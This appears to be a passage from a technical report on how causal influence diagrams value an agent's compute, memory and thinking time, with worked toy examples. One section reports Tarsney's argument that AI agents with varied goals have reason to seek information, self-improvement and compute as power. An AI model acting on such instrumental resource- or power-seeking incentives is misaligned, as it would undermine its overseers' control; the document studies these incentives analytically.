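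Without that arrow, the agent sees only the store. A path now runs from the store back to the bit and forward to the reward. It is a fork at the bit, which the agent no longer observes, so the path is open and the store is requisite. The minimal reduction keeps the link, and the directed path from the store through the report to the reward means that the diagram admits value of control. The best policy is to report whatever the store holds, which is right with probability $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. Control over the store would let the agent replace the faulty copying with perfect copying:

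$$\max_{g^S} \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{g^S}) - \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}) = 1 - 0.9 = 0.1.$$

This is also the value of recall, because an agent that remembered the bit would score 1. Losing the store altogether would lower the score by more, from 0.9 to 0.5, because the agent would have to guess.

The agent can also have a reason to buy memory. Suppose that before it sees the bit, it can buy a store that never fails for 0.05, and in the evening it remembers whether it did. The optimal agent buys the store and nets 0.95 instead of 0.9. If the store then behaves as though the agent had not bought it, and nothing else changes, the expected reward drops by 0.1 under every optimal policy. The agent therefore has an ICI on the store when it decides whether to buy it. In the same arrangement with compute, the agent never rented.

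The analysis becomes harder if the agent decides what to write in the store. It can write the bit or its opposite, and either works if the evening rule matches. No evening rule is best for every morning rule, so the diagram is not soluble, and the theorem of van Merwijk and colleagues about diagrams with several decisions does not apply. Nilsson and Lauritzen prove that a diagram with all the no-forgetting arrows is always soluble, so this difficulty arises only when the agent can forget. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (2011) shows that finding the best strategy is NP-complete even when no two nodes have more than one path between them and no variable has more than three values, which means that no efficient general method is known even for these simple diagrams.

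Some forgetting does not show up as a missing arrow. Fox and colleagues call an agent forgetful if it loses an observation or the outcome of an earlier decision, and absent-minded if it cannot tell whether it has already made the decision. Their example of absent-mindedness, from Piccione and Rubinstein, is a driver who cannot tell which of two exits she is at. She earns 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for the second and 1 for driving past both. She has to use the same rule at both exits, and the best one is to drive on with probability 2/3, which earns 4/3 on average. If she could keep count, she would earn 4. Ordinary diagrams of a forgetful and an absent-minded agent can be identical. Fox and colleagues distinguish them by adding a node for the rule behind each decision, and the absent-minded agent has one such node for both decisions.

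Whether to leave out an arrow depends on the system. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for software to forget. For privacy, a driving assistant may have to judge a driver's skill without storing data about that person. An agent that developers test in simulation may later have to act without knowing how it behaved in the test. The first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em poker forgot unimportant parts of the past to save compute, which they used for a more detailed model of the present. A missing arrow would show what they forgot, but the diagram would still give no value to the compute they saved.

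### Memory as working space

The formula agent also needs memory to keep track of which assignments it has tried. But it can still see the formula when it answers, so if the analyst adds a node for working space with an arrow into the answer, the minimal reduction deletes that arrow, just as it deletes the one from compute.

The same memory chip can serve as both working space and storage. To distinguish these uses, the analyst can ask whether the agent, given unlimited calculation, could reconstruct the contents from what it observes when it decides. If it could, the memory is working space and the diagram gives it no value; otherwise, the memory is storage.

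Suppose the agent hears the formula once and can store only one bit. If it stores its verdict, that bit is requisite, because the formula is gone. This analysis is correct for an agent that can't hear the formula again. For an agent that can reread it, deleting the formula's arrow just to make the working appear in the analysis would be a mistake. The diagram would then describe an agent without the formula, and some of the value it gave to the working would come from replacing information the real agent still has.

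### Time spent thinking

Deliberation time appears in the diagram only as a penalty. Suppose the formula agent chooses in advance whether to think for 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps, and its accuracy on a harder set of formulas is 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.85 respectively. Each step of delay reduces its utility by 0.08. In the diagram, the choice of steps has one arrow to the answer and another to a second utility node for the delay penalty.

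| Steps | Real accuracy | Real net reward | Net reward in the standard diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The real agent should stop after two steps, because the third adds only 0.05 to its accuracy and carries a penalty of 0.08. In the standard diagram, its accuracy is 1 however many steps it takes, so the optimal policy is to answer immediately. An agent that followed this policy would get a net score of 0.5 instead of 0.64.

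The minimal reduction deletes the link from steps to the answer but leaves the arrow from steps to the time penalty. The analyst therefore finds an incentive to save time but none to use it for thinking. The real agent also has an incentive to save time, but the benefit of thinking offsets it. If the penalty were more than 0.2 per step, the standard advice to answer at once would be right, though for the wrong reason. The advice is worst when the penalty is small. At 0.01 per step, three steps of thinking would net 0.82, while answering at once would earn 0.5.

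Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, separates the value of a result from the losses incurred in computing it and describes a similar peak. His example is a computer system deciding whether to treat an intensive-care patient whose breathing is getting worse. The longer it computes, the more precisely it estimates the chance that the patient has a certain condition, but the longer the patient waits for a decision. The net value therefore rises to a maximum and then falls. If the patient suddenly deteriorates, a cruder method that improves faster at first can become the better choice. Horvitz draws the value curves to illustrate the trade-off, not from measured data.

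### Waiting for new evidence

An agent can also wait because it expects to learn something, and the standard diagram represents both what it gains and what it loses by this kind of delay. For example, instead of thinking for three steps, the agent could wait for three laboratory results, one per step, about a condition that half of all patients have. The first result settles the question in 40% of cases, the first two together in 60%, and all three in 70%. In the remaining cases the agent guesses, so its accuracy is again 0.5 before any results, then 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85 after each successive one.

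Since the agent does not observe the condition, each result gives it information about the condition, and the links from the results to the diagnosis are requisite. With a delay cost of 0.08 and a waiting time fixed in advance, the optimal agent in the diagram waits two steps and nets 0.64. This agent and the one that thinks about formulas have the same accuracy curve and the same best stopping point, but the diagram gives the right answer only for the one that waits for results. Horvitz's diagrams show the same difference. His basic diagram for medical diagnosis already includes a decision about further testing, but he has to add nodes and arrows to cover the cost of computation.

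The analyst can distinguish further thought from new evidence by asking whether anything that reaches the agent during the delay depends on a variable it doesn't already observe. A second doctor who rereads the same scan adds further thought, while one who examines the patient may add new evidence.

Unread material is a borderline case. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that has to guess a bit from a long sequence of noisy signals and loses a little utility for each signal it reads. After enough signals, reading another would improve the guess too little to make up for the lost utility, so the agent ignores the rest. They use this to explain why people give early evidence too much weight. If the analyst draws an arrow from every signal to the guess, the agent observes them all without losing utility and has no reason to stop. To show the stopping point, the analyst has to treat each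 signal as unobserved until the agent reads it, and subtract utility for each reading.

Some new facts are useful only because they save work. In another example from Halpern and colleagues, a secret is locked in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. Learning the first 20 digits tells the agent nothing about the secret, so a standard calculation of the value of information gives them no value. But at a thousand tries a second, trying every combination takes about 35 years, or about 17 minutes if half the digits are known. The diagram can show this benefit only if it includes a penalty for each try.

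An unmodified diagram treats the resources as follows:

| Resource | What the diagram shows | Result in the example | Result for the real agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Nothing, because its link to the answer is nonrequisite | Larger budget worth 0 | Worth 0.3 |
| Storage, with an arrow from the earlier observation to the later decision | Nothing, because the store is nonrequisite | Perfect store worth 0 | Worth 0 if the agent still knows the bit, 0.1 if it has only the store |
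| Storage, without that arrow | A requisite observation with value of control | Perfect store worth 0.1 | Worth 0.1 |
| Working space | Nothing, as with compute | Worth 0 | Worth something if the calculation needs it |
| Time spent thinking | The cost only | Answer at once | Think for two steps |
| Time spent waiting for new evidence | The cost and the benefit | Wait two steps | Wait two steps |

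## Adding the result of a computation as something the agent observes

The standard diagram gives the right value to a laboratory result but no value to a conclusion the agent reaches by thinking. The oldest fix, which decision analysts have used since the 1960s, treats the computation as a laboratory test. The agent uses resources to run it, observes the result, and then acts. This report uses published definitions to apply the method to the formula agent and to work out which links the graphical tests delete, but this application has not itself been published.

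### Paying for a calculation

Matheson (1968), in *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, asked how much a company should spend on calculations before it makes a decision. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted the paper in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. In its example, a company bids for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or what its rivals will bid. It thinks that its cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 million dollars, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2 million. If it bids $b$ million and expects a cost of $\bar p$ million, its expected profit is

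$$\tfrac{1}{2}(b - \bar p)(2 - b),$$

because it wins with probability $(2-b)/2$. The best bid is $1 + \bar p/2$. With $\bar p = 0.5$, the company bids 1.25 million and expects to make \$281,250.

A full analysis of the cost would lead to one of two new distributions, which the company considers equally likely, with means of one third and two thirds of a million dollars. Adjusting its bid to the result would raise the company's expected profit to \$284,722. If the analysis costs \$3,000, the company gains \$472 overall. It does better with a rough simulation that draws random costs from whichever distribution the full analysis would have produced. If the simulation costs \$400 plus \$350 per draw, three draws are best, with a net gain of \$820.

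Matheson requires the possible results of the analysis, weighted by their probabilities, to average out to the company's original beliefs. Writing $o$ for the cost and $d$ for the result,

$$P(o) = \sum_d P(d)\,P(o \mid d).$$

An observation meets the same condition, so the mathematics of buying a calculation is the same as that of buying evidence.

The full analysis includes some new evidence, since the company also consults experts. The simulation is closer to pure thinking. The company gathers its data before drawing any samples. The data and the cost model then determine which distribution is correct, so the company is unsure only because it has not done the calculation.

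### Horvitz's two diagrams

Horvitz brought computation into the influence diagram itself. His basic diagram for medical diagnosis has five nodes:

- the disease that the patient has;
- the observed symptoms, which depend on the disease;
- a decision about whether to do further tests;
- a decision about which diagnosis to adopt;
- the value of the outcome, which depends on both the diagnosis adopted and the actual disease.

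Besides nodes for the costs of computing, the extended diagram adds a metalevel decision, which is a decision about how to think. Here it concerns the form in which the computer will tackle the diagnosis, and making it has a cost too. The agent now maximises "comprehensive value", which Horvitz writes as

$$V_c = F(V_o, V_i, \phi).$$

$V_o$ is the value of knowing more about the patient, $V_i$ is the value lost by computing, and $\phi$ accounts for any dependence between the two.

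The benefit of computing enters through $V_o$, again as information. In Horvitz's intensive-care example, the computer already has the symptoms and a medical model, which together determine the exact probability of the condition, but it hasn't yet calculated that probability. Horvitz values a more precise estimate by how much it improves the choice between treating the patient and not treating. *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, which followed two years later, defines the expected value of a computation much as Matheson did, using the likelihood of each probability distribution the computation might produce.

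The agent still has to know what a computation is likely to yield before it runs it. Horsch and Poole (2013), in *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement*, estimated this from experience. Their program solves influence diagrams gradually. It starts with a policy that ignores every observation, and at each step it makes the action in one situation depend on one more observation. They subtract the cost of computing from the value of the policy, and estimate the value of the next step as

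$$\frac{EV^* - EV}{n},$$

where $EV$ is the value of the current policy, $EV^*$ that of the best one, and $n$ the number of steps open to the program. Since the program doesn't know $EV^*$, they predicted it with a formula fitted to 100 small random problems.

The formula was tested on 16 larger maze problems. The best attainable reward was known for only two of them, and it was 1 in both. The formula first predicted about 0.33 for each, but after 30 steps it predicted 1.07 and 1.08, which are above the maximum. Valuing steps one at a time is also hard because two observations are sometimes useful only in combination, so the step that produces the first appears worthless.

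Computing helps Horsch and Poole's program make better use of observations that were available from the start, but unlike Matheson's company, the program gets no new information about the world. The formula agent is in the same situation.

### A report on the true answer

For the formula agent, the repair adds two nodes to the diagram. The node $S$ is the true answer, which is 1 if the formula can be satisfied and 0 if not. The node $\hat S$ is the report from the agent's solver program. The report matches the true answer with probability 0.6 on small compute and 0.9 on large.

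```
Rent (D1) ───► Compute (C) ───► Report (Ŝ) ───► Answer (D2) ───► Reward (R)
                                     ▲                                ▲
                                     │                                │
             Formula (F) ───► True answer (S) ────────────────────────┘
```

The agent also sees the formula and its compute budget when it answers, but the diagram omits those two information links for readability. Suppose the agent considers both answers equally likely after reading any formula but before running the solver. The model then represents $S$ as a fair coin toss, whatever the formula is.

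This time the minimal reduction deletes nothing. The path $\hat S \leftarrow S \rightarrow R$ is a fork at the true answer, which the agent does not observe, so the path is open and the report is requisite. The link from the budget survives too. On the path $C \rightarrow \hat S \leftarrow S \rightarrow R$, the report is a collider that the agent observes, which opens the path. This is sensible, because an agent needs to know its budget to judge how far to trust the report. The formula is requisite because it might carry information about the true answer. The directed path

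$$D_1 \rightarrow C \rightarrow \hat S \rightarrow D_2 \rightarrow R$$

therefore survives. The diagram is soluble because the agent sees its budget when it answers, so by the theorem of van Merwijk and colleagues it admits value of information for the report.

The best policy is to give whatever answer is in the report. This earns 0.6 on the small budget and 0.9 on the large one, so the larger budget is worth 0.3, as it is for the real agent. If renting the larger budget costs 0.2, the agent nets 0.7 with the rental and 0.6 without it, so it rents. At a price of 0.4, it would net only 0.5 with the rental, so it would not rent.

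At the lower price of 0.2, the agent also has an ICI on compute when it decides whether to rent. If it paid to rent but compute stayed as if it had not, its expected reward would drop by at least 0.3 under every optimal policy. An agent that would answer optimally on either budget has this incentive even at 0.4, when renting is not worth the price.

These values depend on what the agent believed before it ran the solver. Suppose it knows that 70% of the formulas can be satisfied. On the small budget, it does best to ignore the report and always say yes, which is right 70% of the time. The larger budget still gives 0.9, so its advantage over the small one is now only 0.2.

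### The same computation drawn two ways

The solver is a program that reads the formula and prints "yes" or "no". An analyst who draws only what the machine does will give the report arrows from the formula and the budget, and will leave out the true answer:

```
Rent (D1) ───► Compute (C) ───► Report (Ŝ) ───► Answer (D2) ───► Reward (R)
                                     ▲                                ▲
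                                     │                                │
                                Formula (F) ──────────────────────────┘
```

The agent again sees the formula and the budget. The report is now a thought derived entirely from the agent's observations, so it is nonrequisite and the minimal reduction deletes its link to the answer. The reduction also deletes the budget's link. Compute is worth 0 and the agent never rents, as in the earlier renting diagram, even though the machine, the program and its accuracy have not changed.

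If arrows have to follow the real mechanism, the second drawing is correct. A solver receives a string of symbols as input, and it gets no separate signal from whether the formula can be satisfied. The first drawing also admits value of control for the true answer, because an agent that could make $S$ equal 1 for every formula would always win by saying yes. But nobody can change whether a formula can be satisfied without changing the formula.

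The extra arrow also doesn't give compute a value by itself. If the analyst keeps the first drawing but uses the real function, $S = s(F)$, the best policy again earns 1 without the report. The graphical test still keeps the report's link, because d-separation uses only the arrows, and other functions with the same arrows would leave the true answer uncertain.

A stricter version of the test, called D-separation with a capital D, accounts for deterministic nodes. Shachter (2013), in *Bayes-Ball*, credits it to Geiger, Verma and Pearl (1990). Under this test, a node is "functionally determined" if the observed variables fix its value. In one of Shachter's examples, two coin tosses decide whether a contestant wins a prize, so anyone who sees both coins knows the result. A functionally determined node blocks every path through it, except those on which it is a collider. *Causal Reasoning with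 Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) restates the criterion for structural causal models, the kind of model used here.

If the analyst marks $S$ as a deterministic function of the formula, D-separation blocks the path $\hat S \leftarrow S \rightarrow R$ at $S$, and the report becomes nonrequisite. Another paper by Shachter, *A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013), describes an operation that gives the same result by replacing each arrow out of a deterministic node with arrows from that node's parents. Applying it to $S$ turns the first drawing into the second.

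Shachter shows the same effect in an example where a decision maker designs a real experiment, sees its result, and then chooses an action whose benefit depends on an unknown state of the world. The result is requisite for choosing the action, but not if the decision maker can observe the state directly. Similarly, the solver's output is not requisite for an agent that knows everything that follows from the formula, because the agent already knows what the output would be once it has read the formula.

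| How the analyst models the report | d-separation | D-separation | Value of larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed from the formula | Deletes the link | Deletes the link | 0 |
| Reading of the true answer, which the formula fixes | Keeps the link | Deletes the link | 0 |
| Reading of the true answer, which is uncertain given the formula | Keeps the link | Keeps the link | 0.3 |

### Uncertainty about what logic already settles

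The repair therefore works only if the agent can be uncertain about something that follows from what it knows. This is called logical uncertainty. The opposite assumption, that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, is called logical omniscience.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, argue that standard decision theory gives poor guidance because it assumes logical omniscience. In their example, an agent can either take 0.6 for certain or bet on the $10^{100}$th binary digit of $\pi$ and receive its value, 0 or 1. Under the standard theory, the agent should work out the digit and take the bet if it is 1. This doesn't help, because probably no real agent can do the calculation. If the agent can't predict the digit better than chance, it seems rational to take the 0.6.

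Their own theory applies to an agent that faces a long sequence of decisions. The agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. In the long run, the agent must not expect more reward than it gets on average. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and can keep rejecting it only if the rewards fall ever further short of the promises. If such an agent faces repeated bets on distant digits of $\pi$ that it can't predict, it learns to value each bet at one half.

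They also prove that if one option always gives a random reward with a certain mean, the agent learns to earn at least that mean. The proof also covers rewards that only look random to an agent with limited compute. This could apply to an agent that checks many formulas. At a price of 0.2, the option "rent, then repeat the report" gives an average reward of 0.7, so an agent that can't predict when the solver will be wrong should learn to earn at least that much. The theory requires rewards between 0 and 1, so the rewards must first be rescaled.

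The theory doesn't supply probabilities for a single hard question. An agent that satisfies it may value its first bets on $\pi$ very badly, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to accept on an unproved conjecture. The report node is therefore best supported when the agent has a track record on similar problems, and for a one-off question the analyst has to assume the probabilities.

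### Thinking as free information

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats thinking as information in an argument about what AI agents will want. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. Information never narrows this range, because the agent can always ignore it. He counts as information both new evidence and "cognitive self-improvements" that extract more from existing evidence, and concludes that agents with widely differing goals have reason to seek both.

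Tarsney connects this to a theorem by I. J. Good, which states that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. If $i$ is what the agent might learn and $a$ is an action, then

$$\sum_i P(i)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U} \mid a, i] \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_i P(i)\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U} \mid a, i] = \max_a \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U} \mid a].$$

On the left, the agent chooses after learning $i$. In the middle, it has to pick the same action for every $i$, so it can't do better than on the left. The final equality needs the same averaging condition that Matheson imposed.

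If the formula agent considers both answers equally likely and has no report, any way of answering is right half the time. With a report from the large budget, it can be right with any probability from 0.1, by always contradicting the report, to 0.9, by always repeating it. So the report gives it more power in Tarsney's sense. A logically omniscient agent could already be right with any probability from 0 to 1, so the report would add nothing. The benefit of better thinking, unlike that of new evidence, therefore depends on logical uncertainty. Tarsney acknowledges that his account of information involves some idealisation. He treats compute separately, as an all-purpose resource like money, and considers the argument for that "a bit more tenuous". Adding a report node gives a more direct argument that compute can increase power, because it treats the result of a computation as information.

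The theorem uses the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. If the agent trusts a solver that is right only 40% of the time, following the free report lowers the agent's accuracy from 50% to 40%.

### Whether to allow the uncertainty

The choice depends partly on what the diagram describes. Horsch and Poole say that an influence diagram models a decision maker's subjective beliefs. On that reading, an agent that has read the formula can still be uncertain about the true answer, just as it is about the digit of $\pi$. Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams to show how variables really affect each other, which makes an arrow from a mathematical truth to a solver hard to justify.

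An analyst who accepts logical uncertainty can keep the standard tests and the free choice among policies, but must choose probabilities for logical facts, and simple choices can be inconsistent. Suppose the list of formulas includes $F$, $G$ and "$F$ and $G$", and in the model a separate fair coin toss decides whether each can be satisfied. The impossible case where "$F$ and $G$" can be satisfied but $F$ cannot then has probability 1/4. Removing every such contradiction would require the reasoning that the agent has not yet done.

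The solver's errors need the same care. If the analyst draws three small-budget reports with independent errors, the majority answer is right with probability

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648,$$

so the model recommends running the solver three times. But a solver that follows the same steps each time will make the same mistake each time, and the real accuracy stays at 0.6. To avoid this, the analyst has to give all three reports a shared source of error.

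Even with these corrections, the model includes only the thinking that the analyst has drawn as a report. It still assumes that the agent interprets the report perfectly and effortlessly, and that it makes the best choice about whether to rent, so something must already have optimised that choice.

An analyst who rejects logical uncertainty has to treat the true answer as fixed by the formula, so the report has no value in the diagram, even though the diagram's price calculation matched the real agent's. Compute can have value on this view only if the analyst drops the assumption that the agent can use every function from formulas to answers.

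## Letting compute limit which policy the agent can use

There are two ways to drop the assumption that the agent can use every function from formulas to answers. The analyst can impose a fallible rule on the answering step, or let the agent choose the best rule from a limited set. The results below about the formula agent, and about an agent that compares two bits, follow from published definitions but are unpublished.

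### A fixed rule for the answer

*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) describes the basic operation of turning a decision node into an ordinary variable once the decision has a strategy. The variable has the same parents as the decision node and follows the strategy. A rule that an analyst assigns to a later decision in this way is an imputed policy.

In the diagram where the formula agent first decides whether to rent a larger computer ($D_1$) and then answers ($D_2$), we can give the answer node a random whole number from 1 to 10 as input, with each equally likely. The node returns the right answer if the number is at most 6 on the small budget, or at most 9 on the large budget. The accuracies are now 0.6 and 0.9, as in the real system.

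A standard formula for fallible rules is the softmax, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta\, U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\, U(a')}}.$$

The number $\beta$ is the rule's precision. If the right answer is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the rule picks the right answer with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + 1)$, so an accuracy of $p$ requires $\beta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This makes $\beta$ 0.405 for the small budget and 2.197 for the large one.

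Xu, Pushp and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Making Among Bounded Rational Agents*, derive a more general version in which the agent starts from a default policy and can move only a limited distance from it. At $\beta = 0$ the agent follows its default, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the best action. In their simulations, each flying robot swaps places with the one opposite while avoiding collisions. Xu and colleagues set the precision of all but one robot to 0.05 and varied the precision of the last. At 0.01 that robot climbed out of the way and took a detour, and at 0.13 it pushed the others aside and flew almost straight. Changing one number can therefore produce different degrees of competence, though Xu and colleagues chose the values themselves and assumed that every robot knew the others' levels.

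The imputed rule leaves renting as the only decision, so the published single-decision tests apply. At a rental price of 0.1, the agent nets 0.8 if it rents and 0.6 if it doesn't, so it rents. If the agent rented but compute took the value it would have had without renting, the agent would net $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$. The difference of 0.3 shows that the agent has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on compute.

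| How the analyst draws the answer | Rule for answering | Path from renting to reward | Gain from the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Best of all possible rules | Gone once the analyst deletes nonrequisite links | 0 |
| Ordinary variable | Always right | Intact | 0 |
| Ordinary variable | Right with probability 0.6 or 0.9 | Intact | 0.3 |

So turning the decision into an ordinary variable restores the path, but it does not by itself give compute a value. The 0.3 comes entirely from the two accuracies that the analyst put in. The change also makes the graphical test less informative, because the graph doesn't distinguish a perfect solver from a poor one and now admits an ICI on compute even when the imputed rule is perfect.

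The right drawing depends on whether the answering step would adapt to a change in the reward. If the designers reverse the grader so that it rewards wrong answers, a solver program that keeps printing its verdict earns 0.1 on the large budget, and an ordinary variable describes it well. An agent that takes the reward into account would start giving the opposite answer and earn 0.9. The softmax formula can represent this change because it includes the utility. But the rule then depends on how the reward works as well as on the formula and the budget, and the plain diagram has no arrow for the dependence on the reward.

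The softmax has other effects that an analyst may not want. If the reward for a right answer doubles, accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.69 on the small budget and from 0.9 to 0.99 on the large one. A higher reward may make people try harder, but it can't help a program that has run out of steps. The error rate is also the same for "$p$ and not $p$" as for a formula with 30 variables. And if 70% of the formulas can be satisfied, an agent on the small budget could still choose to always say yes and score 0.7, but the imputed rule holds it at 0.6.

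### A set of policies for each budget

The second repair leaves the agent that choice. For each compute level $c$, let $\mathcal{P}_c$ be the set of policies available at that level, and let the sets grow, so that $\mathcal{P}_c \subseteq \mathcal{P}_{c'}$ whenever $c \le c'$. The best attainable score at level $c$ is

$$V(c) = \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{P}_c} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}],$$

and the value of moving from $c$ to $c'$ is $V(c') - V(c)$.

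Suppose the small budget is enough to settle the easiest fifth of the formulas on the list, and the large budget the easiest four fifths. A policy can treat each settled formula separately, but has to give one common answer to all the rest. If half the formulas at every level of difficulty can be satisfied, that common answer is right half the time, so

$$V(\text{small}) = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6, \qquad V(\text{large}) = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9.$$

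If instead 70% of the formulas can be satisfied, the agent answers yes to every formula it can't settle. The two scores become 0.76 and 0.94, so the larger budget raises the score by only 0.18. The imputed rule did not account for this change in how the agent answers the formulas it can't settle.

More compute can never have a negative value here, as long as nothing else changes. Let $\pi_c$ be a policy that attains the maximum at level $c$. It also belongs to $\mathcal{P}_{c'}$, so the maximum there is at least as high:

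$$V(c') \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[\mathcal{U}] = V(c).$$

"Nothing else changes" is a strong condition. If the larger budget carries a penalty of 0.4, moving to it changes the agent's net score by $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$. The policy sets must also be nested. They are not if the larger program runs so slowly that it misses a deadline, because it then cannot carry out some policies that the smaller one could.

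The proof also assumes that the agent chooses the best policy in its set. This is easy to accept if the set contains the policies that a machine can carry out and a designer has already picked the best one, but harder if the agent has to find the policy itself. A search that examines more candidates, and judges each by a small sample of formulas, can settle on a worse policy than a shorter search would. The analyst could put only the policy that the search finds in each set, but then the sets would no longer be nested and the guarantee would no longer apply.

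The result therefore depends on how the analyst draws up the sets. Xu and colleagues offer a ready-made family, the policies within a distance $K$ of the default $q$:

$$KL(\pi \,\|\, q) \le K.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $KL$, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, in bits. A larger limit $K$ allows every policy that a smaller one does, so the sets of allowed policies are nested. If the formula agent guesses at random by default, and the limit applies to each formula, it needs about 0.029 bits to reach an accuracy of 0.6 and about 0.531 bits to reach 0.9.

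Xu and colleagues describe $K$ as an amount of computation, but for this agent it measures divergence from habit. Saying yes to every formula requires no thought, yet it takes one bit per formula, the same as answering every formula correctly. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues measure computation more directly, by the number of possible trajectories that a robot evaluates. For the formula agent, a limit on running time is the better choice.

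### Deleting links is no longer safe

With restricted policy sets, deleting the links from nonrequisite observations can remove the observation that the agent needs most.

Suppose an agent sees two random bits and has to report whether they differ, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if not. Its compute is so limited that its report can depend on only one input, though it can choose which. Whichever bit it uses, the other is still a fair coin toss, so any report is right half the time and the best score is 0.5. Now add a third input $T$ that carries the worked-out answer, 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match:

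```
Bits (B1, B2) ───► Worked answer (T) ───► Report (D) ───► Reward (R)
    │                                         ▲               ▲
    ├─────────────────────────────────────────┘               │
    └─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────┘
```

The agent can use $T$ as its only input and score 1. But $T$ is a thought derived entirely from observations, so it is nonrequisite, and the minimal reduction deletes its link. The reduced diagram describes an agent that can score at most 0.5.

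Everitt and colleagues prove that a link is safe to delete by giving the original policy a stand-in value for the nonrequisite observation. For Mr Jones's newspaper, the stand-in can be the same every day. A constant doesn't work for $T$, because a policy that always receives "the bits differ" always makes the same report. The stand-in has to be a value that can occur together with the two bits, and for each pair of bits there is only one. The replacement policy therefore has to compute whether the bits differ. This makes the policy depend on both bits, so it lies outside the agent's set. The proof assumes that the agent can use the replacement policy, and here that assumption fails.

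The theorem about value of control also fails. If $T$ is broken and always shows 0, repairing it raises the one-input agent's best score from 0.5 to 1, but the theorem implies that control over $T$ is worth nothing in any model on this graph.

The newspaper's link can still be removed, because the newspaper is independent of the weather, the forecast and everything else that affects the grass. The score of any policy that uses the newspaper is therefore an average of the scores of the policies obtained by fixing it at each of its values, and at least one of these does as well as the average. Fixing the value adds no inputs, so that policy stays within the one-input limit. In general, an analyst can safely delete pure noise of this kind whenever replacing it with a constant keeps the policy inside the allowed set. This argument does not cover an observation that is correlated with the others,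 such as the fitness tracker's distance estimate, so an analyst must check the policy set before removing its link.

In this example, an answer from outside can also replace compute. Without $T$, the ability to use a second input is worth 0.5, because the agent can then compare the bits itself. With $T$ available, that ability is worth nothing. The ability to use a first input is worth nothing without $T$ and 0.5 with it.

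### Decision rules as nodes

The restricted sets are not yet in the diagram, so no arrow shows that compute affects them. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, introduce a notation that comes close to providing that arrow. Their mechanised graph gives every variable an extra parent, which represents how that variable gets its value. For a decision $D$, the extra parent is a decision-rule node $\Pi_D$, whose value is an entire rule. For any other variable $V$, it is a parameter node $\Theta_V$, whose value is the probability distribution of $V$ given its parents. Hammond and colleagues call the extra nodes mechanism variables and the original ones object-level variables.

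Arrows between mechanism variables show what a rule depends on. In Hammond and colleagues' main example, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm's hiring system observes the worker's education but not their temperament. The best hiring rule depends on how common hard workers are and on which workers choose to go to university, so arrows run to the hiring rule from the parameter node for temperament and from the worker's rule. The same notation handles the reversed grader. If the agent learns of the change before it settles on a rule, the change affects the rule through the reward's parameter node, but if the change comes afterwards, the rule stays as it was. Hammond and colleagues call these pre-policy and post-policy interventions.

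A rationality relation determines what the agent does with this information. For each setting of the mechanisms that a rule depends on, the relation gives one or more rules that the agent might adopt. Usually these are the rules with the highest expected utility, but Hammond and colleagues point out that a relation could equally describe an agent that acts at random or minimises its own utility. For agents with limited computation, they suggest a relation that accepts any rule whose expected utility is within some tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best.

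This version is too permissive for the formula agent. A tolerance of 0.4 on the small budget allows every rule with an accuracy of at least 0.6, and a tolerance of 0.1 on the large budget allows every rule with an accuracy of at least 0.9. A perfect rule satisfies both, so the gain from the larger budget could be anything from $-0.1$ (perfect on the small budget, 0.9 on the large one) to 0.4 (0.6 on the small budget, perfect on the large one). The set of acceptable rules also changes in the wrong direction, because more compute means a smaller tolerance and so fewer acceptable rules. To get a gain of 0.3, the analyst needs a relation that selects either the best rule in $\mathcal{P}_c$ or the softmax rule with the right precision, and the definition permits both kinds of relation.

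The graphical tests also depend on the choice of relation. Hammond and colleagues prove that one test identifies exactly which mechanisms matter to a rule when agents play best responses. They explain how to derive tests for other relations by finding the probabilities that determine which rules the relation allows. An analyst who adds compute limits can't assume that the best-response test still holds.

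### An arrow from compute to the rule

The natural way to draw rented compute is then as follows, with the formula left out for readability:

```
Rent (D1) ───► Compute (C) ───► Answering rule (Π2) ───► Answer (D2) ───► Reward (R)
```

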